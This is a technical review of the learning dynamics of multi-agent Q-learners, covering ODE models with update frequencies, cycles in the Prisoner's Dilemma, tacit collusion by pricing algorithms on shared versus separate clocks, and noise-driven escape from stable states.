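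Barfuss (2021), in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, tested how large the batches must be for a batch-learning algorithm to match the map, using ten runs over 100 policy updates. One test had a single agent that could act safely or take risks that might degrade its environment. With batches of 50 rounds, the agent did not learn to act safely while the environment was prosperous. With 500 it did, but its path differed from the map's. With 5,000 the algorithm and the map agreed almost perfectly, but at that size 100 updates take 500,000 rounds. In two-agent games, batches of 500 gave a good match.

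Much of that batch size serves to reduce noise. An action with probability π occurs at least once in a batch of size K with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K, so an agent that cooperates 23% of the time will cooperate at least once in more than 99% of batches of 20. But an action with probability 0.001 has only a 39% chance of occurring even in a batch of 500. Batches even out the update frequencies only if they are much longer than the average wait for the rarest action.

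### A map that includes the frequencies

Goll and colleagues changed the model instead of the learner. In any round, an agent chooses action a with probability π(a) and closes a fraction α of the gap to the target. Otherwise Q(a) stays where it is. The average of these two outcomes is

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α π(a) [ r(a) + γ · max Q − Q(a) ]

There are four such equations, one for each action of each agent. If all four values start at zero, both agents cooperate half the time, and the average rewards are 1.5 for cooperation and 3 for defection. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step of the map raises Q(C) by 0.0075 and Q(D) by 0.015.

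The map gives the exact average of the next step, given the current values. Over many steps it is an approximation, because it continues from that average instead of from a state the random learner could have reached. The factors π(a) are the entries of the frequency matrix and also appear in the ODE in Kerzreho's theorem. The small-step limit of ordinary Q-learning is therefore this map in continuous time, whereas the replicator equation is the limit of a different algorithm. Hu and colleagues had already included update frequencies in a 2022 model of large populations, but only for a discount factor of zero.

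One can't reduce the four equations to two, because the level of the values now affects how the policy changes. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and both values of one agent are 5 points below their resting values, with the opponent's policy unchanged. Each value is then 1 point below its current target. If both rose at the same speed, their difference and the policy would stay the same. But the agent defects 77% of the time, so Q(D) rises more than three times as fast as Q(C), and the agent defects even more. If both values are 5 points too high, Q(D) falls faster and the agent cooperates more. Low starting values therefore strengthen the agent's existing preference, while high ones make it choose the other action more often.

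### What the learners do

Goll and colleagues compared the models with actual Q-learners at a temperature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01. They mostly used discount factors of 0 and 0.8. The starting values were around the lowest or highest long-run value the payoffs allow, which is 0 or 25 for a discount factor of 0.8.

With a discount factor of 0.8 and values starting near 0, the older models settle at the resting point within a few hundred steps. This is consistent with the eigenvalues: the disturbance to the policies that decays most slowly shrinks by about 0.8% per step, so it loses 99% of its size in about 560 steps.

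The learners behaved very differently. In one run, they started with cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48. After a few hundred steps, one agent almost always defected while the other still cooperated fairly often, and this looked stable. After about 70,000 steps, the pattern broke down and the two policies began to oscillate indefinitely. The earlier run with two million steps of apparent cooperation started at 0.9 and 0.7. When cooperation ended, the agents fell into the same lopsided pattern and finally into the same oscillation. These are single runs, and the timings vary between runs.

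At a discount factor of 0, averages over five runs ended near the resting point of the older models but took different paths there. At 0.8, the policies cycled, and the cycles were not centred on that point. The metastable phases did not occur when the values started near 25, which is consistent with the idea that high starting values make agents try both actions.

The new map reproduces all of this, including the rough timescales. But if both agents start with exactly the same values, the map keeps them identical, and they converge to the resting point even at a discount factor of 0.8. Real learners cannot do this because they soon receive different rewards, which makes their values differ.

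### Why learning can look finished

The long quiet phases come from drift so slow that it looks like rest. In the lopsided pattern, one agent almost always defects and the other cooperates about 27% of the time. The first agent's targets are then 9.1 for cooperation and 10.4 for defection, as in the earlier example. If its Q-values reached those targets, it would cooperate about 22% of the time. Its Q(D) reaches 10.4 quickly, but its Q(C) stays far below 9.1 because the agent almost never cooperates and so almost never learns that cooperation has become more valuable.

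The length of this phase is easy to estimate. If Q(D) exceeds Q(C) by d at a temperature of 1, the agent cooperates about once in every exp(d) rounds. Each time, it closes a fraction α of the gap G between Q(C) and its target. The time needed to make up the difference is therefore roughly

exp(d) / (α G)

For d = 8, G = 7 and a learning rate of 0.01, this is about 43,000 rounds. For d = 8.5 it is 70,000, which matches the length of the phase in the first run. Each further increase of 1 in d multiplies the time by 2.7, so a modest change in the starting values can lengthen the phase from thousands of rounds to millions.

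Mutual cooperation lasts longer because the difference between the values is larger. Suppose two identical agents start with a cooperation probability of 0.9 and values near zero. According to the map, Q(C) climbs towards 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Q(D) rises a little at first and then nearly stops at about −0.7, although its target is now about 17. With a difference of 15.7, each agent defects about once in six million rounds. Each defection raises Q(D) by only 0.18, so the next one comes slightly sooner. Adding up these waiting times gives roughly 40 million rounds before cooperation ends. Goll and colleagues give two figures for this trajectory's convergence time, 40 million steps in one place and four billion in another, and the estimate supports the smaller one.

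None of this requires noise, since a solution of the mean ODE with the correct frequencies drifts the same way. The drift is hard to see in the policy, where a probability may change from one in six million to one in five million, but it is visible in the Q-values. Goll and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look at every Q-value before concluding that learning has converged. Comparing each Q-value with its current target would be a more direct check. In the cooperative phase, Q(D) is nearly 18 points below its target, so the learners have not converged.

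### How the cycle works

The lopsided phase ends when the Q(C) of the constant defector, agent 2, has caught up and agent 2 begins to cooperate again. Agent 2's cooperation raises the value of both of agent 1's actions. Agent 1 defects more often than it cooperates, so its Q(D) rises much faster than its Q(C), and it almost stops cooperating.

This lowers agent 2's targets towards 4 and 5, the values against a constant defector. Its Q(D) falls first because agent 2 still defects in most rounds. Its Q(C) lags behind again, but this time the lag makes cooperation look relatively good, so agent 2 cooperates much more. Agent 1 is now the constant defector with an outdated Q(C), and the sequence repeats with the roles reversed. Later repetitions of the cycle are shorter than the first quiet phase.

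Uneven updating thus makes the moving target problem much worse. The two targets move almost together, but the Q-learner tracks one promptly and the other late, and it chooses actions based on the difference between its two estimates.

### Missing frequencies or discrete time?

Unlike the replicator equation, the new map includes update frequencies and moves in discrete steps. Calculating the stability of the resting point with and without each feature can show which one causes the cycles. Goll and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of their map numerically and found that the point loses stability at a discount factor of about 0.75. They did not analyse the same equations in continuous time, but the calculation is short.

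Let p = 0.2267 be the probability of cooperation at the resting point, and let w = p(1 − p) = 0.1753. At a temperature of 1, w is the amount by which that probability rises for each unit increase in Q(C). Now disturb the two agents in opposite directions. Agent 1's values change by c for cooperation and d for defection, and agent 2's by −c and −d. Agent 2 then becomes less likely to cooperate by w(c − d). This lowers agent 1's average reward by 3w(c − d) for cooperation and by 4w(c − d) for defection. Since Q(D) is the larger value, d also enters both targets through the discount factor. Without update frequencies, the average changes are

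dc/dt = (−1 − 3w) c + (γ + 3w) d

dd/dt = −4w c + (γ − 1 + 4w) d

The trace of this system is γ + w − 2 and its determinant is (1 − γ)(1 − w), so the eigenvalues are −(1 − γ) and −(1 − w). Both are real and negative for every discount factor below 1, so the disturbance dies out without oscillating. The first eigenvalue governs the common level of the two values and the second governs their difference. Only the difference affects the policy, so the discount factor does not affect the policy.

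To include the update frequencies, multiply the first equation by p and the second by 1 − p. The trace becomes

0.7733γ − 0.5770

and the determinant becomes p(1 − p)(1 − γ)(1 − w), which is still positive. The trace changes sign at γ = 0.746. Above this value disturbances grow as they oscillate, so the ODE itself starts to cycle there. At the threshold, one oscillation takes about 33 units of ODE time, or 3,300 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

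If both agents are disturbed in the same direction, the trace is 0.7733γ − 1.4230 instead. It is negative for every discount factor below 1 and the determinant is again positive, so identical agents converge even where all others cycle.

The equations also show what goes wrong. At a discount factor of 0.8, the coefficient of d in its own equation is 0.50. A rise in Q(D) thus feeds itself, because the opponent, disturbed in the opposite direction, cooperates more and makes defection pay better. Only Q(C) can restrain this growth, and the agent updates Q(C) less often. If it updates Q(D) R times as often as Q(C), the point is stable as long as

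R (γ − 1 + 4w) < 1 + 3w

At a discount factor of 0.8, the point is stable only if R is below 3.04. The agents defect 3.41 times as often as they cooperate, which puts R above this limit, so the point is unstable.

It remains to add the discrete steps. A map with learning rate α is stable when the trace plus α times the determinant is negative, which is the step-size condition for a pair of complex eigenvalues. The results are as follows:

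| Model | Loses stability without frequencies | Loses stability with frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| ODE | at no discount factor below 1 | at 0.7462 |
| Map, learning rate 0.01 | at no discount factor below 1 | at 0.7457 |
| Map, learning rate 0.5 | at no discount factor below 1 | at about 0.72 |

At the learning rate that Goll and colleagues used, discrete steps move the threshold by 0.0005, and even at a rate fifty times as large they move it by less than 0.03. But the update frequencies determine whether there is a threshold at all. The earlier models failed here because they left out these frequencies. Continuous time contributed almost nothing to the failure, since the batch model uses discrete steps and makes the same wrong prediction as the replicator equation.

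Goll and colleagues simulated the map to see where the growing disturbances lead, and found a stable limit cycle that grows out of the resting point as the discount factor rises. This change is a supercritical Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the counterpart in maps of a supercritical Hopf bifurcation in an ODE. With steps of 0.01, the map stays close enough to the ODE that both should have the same kind of cycle. Above a discount factor of about 0.95 in the map, and 0.955 in the ODE, disturbances near the resting point grow without oscillating.

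Batches offer another check, because they change how often an agent updates each value without changing the average gap. With batches of two rounds, an agent at the resting point updates Q(D) about 2.4 times as often as Q(C), and the threshold rises to a discount factor of 0.946. With batches of three, the ratio is 1.8 and the average dynamics are stable at every discount factor below 1, which removes the cause of the cycle. Batches this small still leave plenty of noise, so the learners will not follow the predicted path closely.

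Finite steps can cause cycles in other games. Barfuss and colleagues studied a version of Matching Pennies with two states in which the players swap roles. At a discount factor of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.02, their model of Q-learning settled on even odds after about 600 steps. At a learning rate of 0.8, it entered a cycle. The agents in their model update equally often, so the cycle comes from the step size, and lowering the learning rate removes it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lower learning rate only slows the cycle.

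### How far the result extends

The threshold of 0.746 depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.3, it is about 0.64. Above a temperature of about 1.42, the resting point is stable at every discount factor below 1. At a discount factor of 0.8, a temperature of 1.08 is enough for stability, whereas the contraction argument guarantees it only above 10. The contraction argument requires a much higher temperature because it guarantees stability from any starting point, while the eigenvalues describe only the response to small disturbances.

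A difference in notation can hide the effect, so two research groups could report opposite results for what looks like the same experiment. Barfuss and colleagues multiply each reward by 1 − γ, which keeps the values on the same scale as the rewards, while Goll and colleagues leave the rewards unscaled. At a discount factor of 0.8, a temperature of 1 with the extra factor corresponds to a temperature of 5 without it. At a nominal temperature of 1, Q-learners with scaled rewards would have a stable resting point at every discount factor.

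The agents here are also as simple as possible. Two agents with identical settings play a game with one state, and they remember earlier rounds only through their values. Goll and colleagues expect similar behaviour in games whose states rarely change. They also suggest that other mechanisms could produce it in games with more agents, even at a discount factor of zero. Their calculations do not cover either case.

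In the one-state game without memory, mutual cooperation can last a while but is always temporary, whereas memory can make it stable. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a related dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other agent b. The agents see what both did in the last round and use the epsilon-greedy rule. Under the Win-Stay, Lose-Shift policy, an agent cooperates if both agents made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. This policy is a stable equilibrium if the discount factor exceeds c/(b − c), which is 0.5 for a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. Cooperation can also be stable without any memory of the other agent, if defection degrades a shared environment and the agents can see the environment's state.

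Uneven update frequencies cannot destabilise these equilibria. Each prescribed action is strictly better than the alternative, so a small change in the values does not alter an epsilon-greedy policy. Close to the equilibrium, every agent therefore faces opponents with fixed policies and its own update is a contraction, so learning is stable at any positive frequencies. The instability in the Prisoner's Dilemma occurs only when policies respond to small changes in values, as Boltzmann policies do.

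But uneven updating also affects epsilon-greedy agents. In the same dilemma without memory or states, Geng and colleagues find an attracting point where Q(C) = Q(D) and the agents cooperate more often than they defect. It exists when ε is below 1 − √(c/b), or 0.42 in the example, and agents with high enough starting values converge to it. Defection always earns exactly c more, so an ODE with equal update frequencies would move Q(D) − Q(C) towards c and could not have such a point. Real learners can have one because they update an action's value only after choosing that action. If two similar agents tend to switch actions together, each mostly samples cooperation while the other is also cooperating, and so overestimates what cooperation is worth.

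## Simulations of pricing algorithms on shared and separate clocks

Two firms that can each charge a high or a low price often face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which charging the high price is cooperation. Economists care about learning algorithms that get stuck where cooperation looks as good as defection, because these algorithms could keep prices high without anyone planning it.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, derived an ODE for learners of this kind that fits simulations in which both agents update at the same time. This form of collusion disappeared when Conjeaud and colleagues gave the firms separate clocks, although separate clocks barely change the ODE.

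### A resting point where the preferred action flips

In Banchio and Mantegazza's game, two agents have two dollars each and choose whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally even if only one of them contributed. Contributing counts as cooperation:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2g, 2g | g, 2 + g |
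| **Agent 1 defects** | 2 + g, g | 2, 2 |

Defection always earns 2 − g more than cooperation, so it is the better action for every g in this range, but its advantage shrinks as g approaches 2.

The agents are epsilon-greedy Q-learners without memory. Banchio and Mantegazza obtain an ODE by letting a Poisson clock start each round, with both agents updating at every ring, and applying Kurtz's theorem. The theorem requires a Lipschitz average update, so it applies only while neither agent's preferred action changes. The possible Q-values therefore split into four regions, one for each combination of preferred actions, each with its own linear ODE. With an exploration rate ε of 0.1, agents who prefer cooperation update Q(C) 19 times as often as Q(D), and the ratio is reversed for agents who prefer defection.

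An agent's preferred action flips on the surface where its Q(C) equals its Q(D), and there Banchio and Mantegazza use a differential inclusion. They assume that both agents start with the same values, and prove that every solution then settles at a resting point. One such point, where both agents prefer defection, always exists. A second one lies on the flip surface and exists only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

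When both exist, the starting values determine which one the agents reach. At the point on the surface, the agents keep switching between the two actions but prefer cooperation more than half of the time. One passage of the paper reverses the inequality, but the proof and the simulations both show that cooperation occurs only when the agents explore little.

At an exploration rate of 0.1, the condition becomes g > 2/1.81, or about 1.105. The predictions for several values of g are:

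| Growth factor g | Exploration must be below | Time spent preferring cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.095 | no such resting point |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 99% |

Banchio and Mantegazza simulated Q-learners at this exploration rate, with a learning rate of 0.05, a discount factor of 0.9 and high starting values. The learners mostly defected only when g was low. At higher values of g, they switched between cooperating and defecting, and never defected for long. Over the last 20,000 of 100,000 rounds, they preferred cooperation for close to the predicted share of the time.

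The size of the updates explains the pattern. For g = 1.8, both Q-values are about 35.1 at the resting point. Each time an agent explores by defecting against a cooperator, its Q(D) rises by about 0.015, and enough of these increases make defection look better than cooperation. But when both agents defect, each round lowers Q(D) by about 0.075, five times as much. Neither agent tries cooperation often enough to learn how badly it does against a defector, so the value of cooperation stays high and both agents soon return to it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". The cycle shrinks as the steps shrink, and it becomes a single point in the ODE with equal starting values.

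### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold has a simple interpretation. Since Q(C) and Q(D) are equal at the resting point, the agent must earn as much in the rounds when it cooperates as in the rounds when it defects. This is possible only if the other agent cooperates more often in the first set of rounds than in the second.

Let cooperation cost the agent c and give the other agent b, as in the game of Geng and colleagues. If the other agent's cooperation rate differs by k between the two sets of rounds, the values balance when bk = c. The agents explore independently, so k comes entirely from their switching preferences together. It is largest when they prefer each action half of the time, and it then equals (1 − ε)². A balance therefore requires b(1 − ε)² to be at least c. Apart from the borderline case, this is the condition already given for their game:

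ε < 1 − √(c/b)

The shared-pool game is a special case with c = 2 − g and b = g, because contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 − g, after its share of the return, and raises the other agent's by g. Each agent also receives a fixed 2 per round, but this raises all Q-values equally and so doesn't affect any choice. The two papers therefore give the same threshold. The threshold doesn't contain the discount factor because discounting adds the same amount to the targets of both actions.

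Geng and colleagues also give the share of time w for which the agents prefer cooperation:

w = 1/2 + √[(b(1 − ε)² − c)/(b − c)] / (2(1 − ε))

The share is one half at the threshold and approaches 1 as exploration approaches zero. Geng and colleagues attribute this cooperation to too little exploration and biased estimates. Their explanation is fair, since defection remains the better action throughout. But at g = 1.8, eliminating it through more exploration would require agents to choose at random in two thirds of all rounds, whereas researchers usually set the exploration rate to 0.1 or less.

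### Agents that start with different values

The assumption of equal starting values was misleading in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Boltzmann agents, where identical agents converged and all others cycled.

When Banchio and Mantegazza drop the assumption of equal starting values, the ODE becomes chaotic. In one example, the distance between two solutions with almost identical starting values grew by 20 orders of magnitude. But another trajectory spent more than 90% of its time close to the point where Q(C) equals Q(D) for both agents. The formula for equal starting values also fits simulated learners with different values reasonably well. Long-run averages therefore seem far more predictable than the agents' choices at any given time, although only the symmetric case has a proof.

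Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, simulates learners whose exploration rates can differ. Between phases of joint cooperation and joint defection, one learner cooperates more than the other. The learner that explores more discovers sooner that defection is profitable and exploits the slower one for a while. This gives each learner an incentive to explore more but lowers cooperation overall. Conjeaud proves that when only one learner explores, the other settles on defection and no collusion occurs.

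### Updating all prices in every period

This effect requires uneven update frequencies, since equal ones would move Q(D) − Q(C) towards 2 − g. Banchio and Mantegazza prove a more general result for games in which every player has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do. A learner that updates all its actions at the same relative rate learns its dominant action, as long as its opponents keep trying all of theirs. This holds for any number of opponents, whatever algorithms they use.

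Frequency-adjusted learning is one way to equalise the rates. Another is to update every action's value in each round, using what that action would have earned.

Asker and colleagues compared this with updating only the chosen price, in a market where two firms sell the same product. Each unit costs a firm 2, and the firms choose from 100 prices up to 10. Consumers buy from the cheaper firm, and the firms share the market if their prices are equal. The Nash equilibria are at prices of about 2.03 and 2.13. The algorithms ignore future profits and always choose the price with the highest value. They explore only because all values start between 10 and 20, above any possible profit, so trying a price at first lowers its value and the firm moves on to others.

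The results of 100 simulations of each design were:

| Values updated in each period | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen price only | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10 |
| All prices, with exact profits | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| All prices that a simple rule can correct | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

The simple rule uses only the fact that a higher price never sells more units, which lets a firm tell from its own sales that some of its values for other prices are too high or too low. Even this limited information removed most of the excess. It also made learning faster. Firms that updated only the chosen price took up to 4,600 periods to settle, while those with exact profits took about 105.

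These learners stop changing their prices instead of cycling, because they never experiment once the high starting values have worn off. Two firms that both charge 8.34 earn about 3.17 each per period. Either could earn about 6.2 by charging 0.1 less, but its stored value for that price is below 3.17, mainly because of earlier periods in which the rival was cheaper. The firm never charges that price again, so it never corrects the value.

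*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023), a longer paper, adds random exploration for twice as long as the original learners took to settle, but this lowered prices only to a limited extent. With five firms, prices stayed near the competitive level even when the firms updated only the value of the chosen price. The paper also studies algorithms that remember the last prices and value future profits. These can charge more than the competitive price even when they update all values, though much less than when they update only one. Equal update frequencies therefore remove only one of the causes of high prices.

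### Giving each firm its own clock

In all these simulations, the firms set their prices in the same periods. Conjeaud and colleagues let firms set prices at different times but kept the rule that a firm updates only the value of the price it chose. Each firm has a Poisson clock that rings at an average rate of λ/2. When it rings, that firm updates, and the other firm updates at the same time with probability q, so each firm updates at an average rate of λ(1 + q)/2. Between updates, a firm keeps its price, and its reward is its average profit since its last update.

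The synchrony parameter q can stand for several features of a market. One firm's software may monitor the other's website and react at once to some of its price changes. Some events that trigger updates, such as a surge in demand, may affect both firms. A platform that processes the firms' price changes could set how often it processes them together.

Conjeaud and colleagues first tested learners without memory. The firms sell similar products, so a small price difference makes only some customers switch. With the chosen costs and demand, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The firms choose from 20 prices in a slightly wider range, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a constant exploration rate. A collusion index measures average profits on a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price. Because the prices are discrete, the game has Nash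 equilibria with an index of up to 0.043, so lower values do not count as collusion.

Averaged over 100 runs for each combination of settings, the index rose with q when the exploration rate was held fixed. With fully separate clocks, the outcome was comparable to competition. More exploration first lowered the index and then raised it, but the later rise is mechanical, because firms that often pick prices at random often pick high ones.

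To show the mechanism, one simulation used two learners that could choose only a high or a low price, with an exploration rate of 0.2. During 100,000 updates on a shared clock, the learners alternated between cooperation and defection, and their Q-values stayed high. After the switch to separate clocks, the Q-values fell steadily and the learners ended up defecting most of the time. This is a single run, chosen as representative, but it isolates the effect well because only the clocks changed.

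Conjeaud and colleagues explain the difference between shared and separate clocks by how firms return to high prices. When both firms charge the low price, its estimated value falls until one firm tries the high price again. On a shared clock, the other firm often switches at the same moment, and both profit. With separate clocks, the other firm is still charging the low price. Half the time, the firm that raised its price updates again before its rival updates at all. It then records only the poor profit from charging the high price alone, and returns to the low price.

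Petrol markets offer a rough comparison. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time, and most academic studies that Conjeaud and colleagues cite associate the rule with higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made petrol prices more transparent without setting a common time for changes, and competition increased. The two markets differ in too many ways to attribute the different outcomes to timing alone.

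### Learners that see the rival's price

Conjeaud and colleagues also tested two designs with memory, in which a firm's choice depends on its own last price and its rival's price. One design uses the rival's average price since the firm's last update, and the other uses the rival's current price. The firms had 15 prices, a discount factor of 0.95 and an exploration rate that fell almost to zero over about a million updates per firm. Runs with a lower q lasted longer, so that each firm made the same number of updates on average.

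Learners with memory can punish a rival for cutting its price. To detect this, Conjeaud and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price after training and recorded how both firms reacted. They measured how similar the reactions were, allowing for differences in speed, and grouped them with a clustering algorithm, without labels showing which came from trained learners. If the trained learners shared a pattern of punishment followed by a return to high prices, their reactions would form a separate group.

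More synchrony increased collusion in both designs, but to very different degrees. Firms that saw the rival's current price colluded strongly even with fully separate clocks, and they consistently showed punishment in the tests. Firms that saw only the average price barely did better than random play at low values of q and showed hardly any punishment. There were only ten training runs for each value of q, but the difference between the designs is large.

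The current price probably helps because it lets the firms coordinate without a shared clock. A firm that sees its rival's high price can respond at its next update, so the two don't have to switch at the same moment. The average mixes prices from before and after a change, which makes a punishment or a return to high prices harder to recognise.

### What an ODE could have foreseen

Conjeaud and colleagues do not derive an ODE, but their set-up determines one for learners without memory. Suppose that both firms' policies stay fixed for a while. At any moment, the rival's price is a random draw from its policy πⱼ, independent of firm i's price and of both clocks. Firm i's average profit from a price p therefore has the expected value r(p, πⱼ) for every q. Synchrony affects only how often the firm updates:

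dQᵢ(p)/dt = λ · (1 + q)/2 · α πᵢ(p) [ r(p, πⱼ) + γ · max Qᵢ − Qᵢ(p) ]

The factor (1 + q)/2 is the same for every value of both firms, so it changes the speed of the motion but not its path. Wherever the preferred prices do not change, the small-step ODE is therefore the same for every q, up to a change of time unit. Shared and separate clocks cannot be told apart from this ODE, even though it contains the correct update frequencies. This is an inference from the model, and neither Conjeaud and colleagues nor Banchio and Mantegazza state it.

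The argument does not extend to the learners with memory, because for them q affects which combinations of prices follow one another and therefore changes the targets. A correct ODE would contain q and might predict its effect, but it would have to track 6,750 Q-values and a changing exploration rate.

For the learners without memory, the large steps are one possible explanation of the difference. At a learning rate of 0.1, ten updates replace 65% of a value's old content, so the firm responds to a few recent profits, and it matters a great deal whether its rival changed price at the same moment. The ODE describes averages over many updates, in which such coincidences cancel out. If step size is the whole explanation, the effect of q should vanish at low learning rates.

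The other possibility is that the ODE fails at the flip surface because it no longer determines a single motion there. When both agents are indifferent between their actions, the differential inclusion permits any mixture of the velocities from all four regions. In the shared-pool game with g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, if the agents always switch preferences together, the mixture with 99% cooperation keeps them at the cooperative resting point. If they switch independently, cooperation always earns less than defection, so no mixture can keep both Q-values at rest. In the independent mixture that holds both agents on the surface, each agent cooperates about 44% of the time while their Q-values fall.

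Both motions solve the same inclusion, which doesn't determine which one the agents will follow. A shared clock helps them switch together, while separate clocks make their switching less correlated, though probably not fully independent, because each agent still reacts to the other's behaviour. The fall in Q-values after the change of clocks fits this explanation. Banchio and Mantegazza encountered the same ambiguity when they allowed different starting values. On the part of the surface where all four regions push both agents towards indifference, they used a rule that mixes each agent's preferences separately, and found no resting point.

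Smaller steps may not resolve the ambiguity. Near the surface, the distance to the next flip and the size of each update both shrink with the learning rate, so the agents still flip after a similar number of rounds. The timing of individual updates can therefore matter at any learning rate. Agents on a shared clock can couple even when steps are small. Banchio and Mantegazza also simulated two advertisers choosing which of three keywords to bid on, where bidding on all three is the dominant action. In 18 of 50 runs, each advertiser learned not to bid on the other's favourite keyword, and an example at a learning rate of 0.005 shows the same kind of cycle.

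But when agents have different values, they also make longer excursions away from the surface. These excursions take more updates as the learning rate falls, so the clocks should matter less and less during them. Both explanations may therefore be partly right, and simulations at a single learning rate cannot separate them.

Two further experiments could test whether the large steps or the surface causes the difference in collusion. The first would repeat the comparison of shared and separate clocks at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001, with 10 and 100 times as many updates. If the difference disappeared, the large steps would be responsible, and if it remained, the surface would be the more likely cause. The second would replace epsilon-greedy choice with the Boltzmann rule at a fixed temperature, which removes the surface. The ODE is then the same everywhere for every q, so over any fixed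 span of ODE time the difference between shared and separate clocks should vanish as the learning rate falls. The discount factor at which Boltzmann agents begin to cycle in the Prisoner's Dilemma, about 0.75, should also be the same on both kinds of clock.

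## How long learned cooperation lasts

Pricing algorithms that have kept prices high for a million rounds may still lower them later. If high prices are a stable state of the mean ODE, only noise can end them, and the ODE alone is not enough to predict how long that will take.

### How noise carries learners out of a stable state

Geng and colleagues calculate escape times for the Stag Hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. In their example, each agent earns 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it earns 0 and the defector earns 2. An epsilon-greedy agent plays against a copy of its current policy, averages its experience over a batch of B rounds and then updates its values.

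Averaging makes the noise fall with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves it. An action with probability π occurs only about πB times in a batch, which makes the variance of its update approximately

α² v / (πB)

where v is the variance of the error in a single round. The value of the action that the agent chooses least often is therefore usually the noisiest.

The agent changes its preferred action when the difference Q(C) − Q(D) crosses zero. Let G be the distance of this difference from zero at the stable state, and let σ² measure its noise there. When B/α is large, the expected time to a crossing, in units of ODE time, satisfies

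ln(escape time) ≈ B G² / (α σ²)

The escape time thus grows exponentially with the batch size. Doubling the batch size or halving the learning rate roughly squares the escape time, so 20,000 units becomes about 400 million.

The mean ODE contains G but not σ. With an exploration rate of 0.1, mutual defection has a G of 0.85 and a σ² of about 15.3, while mutual cooperation has a G of 1.85 and a σ² of about 1.75. Defection is noisier because a defector that tries cooperation receives either 4 or 0, while a cooperator that tries defection receives either 2 or 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, each extra round in the batch multiplies the expected time in defection by about 1.6 and the expected time in cooperation by about 300 million.

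Noise can even reverse the ranking of the two states. If the payoffs rise to 2 for mutual defection and 3 for defecting alone, and exploration becomes rare, G is 2 for defection and 1 for cooperation, so defection would be more secure if G alone decided the ranking. But G²/σ² is 0.25 for defection and 1 for cooperation, so the agent spends most of its time cooperating.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the exponential growth. The formula requires many exploratory moves in each batch and treats the payoffs as Gaussian noise, which understates how often a few lucky payoffs of 4 can end defection. Unlike two independent learners, an agent that plays a copy of itself also never has to switch alone. However, Geng and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulations of 105 separate agents on networks, where agents with fewer neighbours had smaller batches and reached cooperation sooner. *Intrinsic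 fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2022) had already linked noise of this kind to cooperation among epsilon-greedy learners.

### Shrinking the steps or waiting longer

A smaller learning rate increases the share of time that learners spend in the more stable state over the long run, but it makes a real run that starts in another state less likely to get there. Suppose a system has two stable states, A and B, with escape times of about exp(0.5/α) and exp(0.6/α), where α is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.05, the escape times are about 22,000 and 163,000 units of ODE time, so over a very long run the learners spend about 88% of their time in B. At a rate of 0.01, B's long-run share rises to 99.995%, but learners that start in A need about 5 × 10²¹ units to leave it.

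The order of limits therefore matters. Kurtz's theorem applies when the time span is fixed and the learning rate shrinks toward zero, and in that limit learners that start in A stay there. If time instead goes to infinity at a fixed learning rate, and the rate shrinks toward zero only afterward, the learners end up in B wherever they started.

B is the stochastically stable state in this example. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability stays above zero as the noise vanishes. This depends on how hard each state is to leave and to reach from the others, whereas ordinary stability concerns small disturbances. *Evolutionary games on graphs* credits Foster and Young with introducing the concept in 1990.

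When a model has several sources of randomness, the answer can also depend on which one vanishes first. In *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Sandholm and Staudigl (2015) distinguish two procedures for populations of agents. One removes the noise in individual decisions and then makes the population infinitely large, while the other makes the population large with the noise fixed. They leave open how far the two procedures agree. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* gives a model in which a population with fixed noise switches from one equilibrium to another and back as it grows. It recommends estimating the actual parameters before choosing a limit.

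### A proof that collusion ends

In the 2026 version of *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao keep the learning rate fixed and let exploration become rare. They study two Q-learners without memory that choose from the same ranked list of actions, such as prices. Their games have four properties:

- When both players choose the same action, a higher action pays both of them more.
- A player that chooses a higher action than its opponent loses and earns a fixed low payoff.
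- At every shared action above the lowest, a player can earn more by choosing some lower action.
- A player never earns less because its opponent chose a higher action.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, price competition between sellers of identical goods, and first- and second-price auctions all fit this description. In each, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose the lowest action, which in an auction is the highest bid.

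Computers store numbers with finite precision, so Xu and Zhao treat the learners as a system with finitely many states. Without exploration, the learners always settle permanently on the same action, which can be any available action, including the most collusive price. They cannot keep choosing different actions, because the player with the higher one keeps losing and lowers its estimate of that action's value until it tries another.

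Exploration changes which of these states last. Xu and Zhao prove that from every collusive state, a single exploratory move can take the learners to another state closer to the Nash equilibrium. The learners can leave the Nash state only if both explore in the same round. At an exploration rate of 0.001, each player explores about once in 1,000 rounds, and both explore together about once in a million. Cutting the rate to 0.0001 makes single explorations ten times rarer and joint ones a hundred times rarer. As the exploration rate approaches zero, the long-run share of time in the Nash state therefore approaches one, so the Nash state is the only stochastically stable state.

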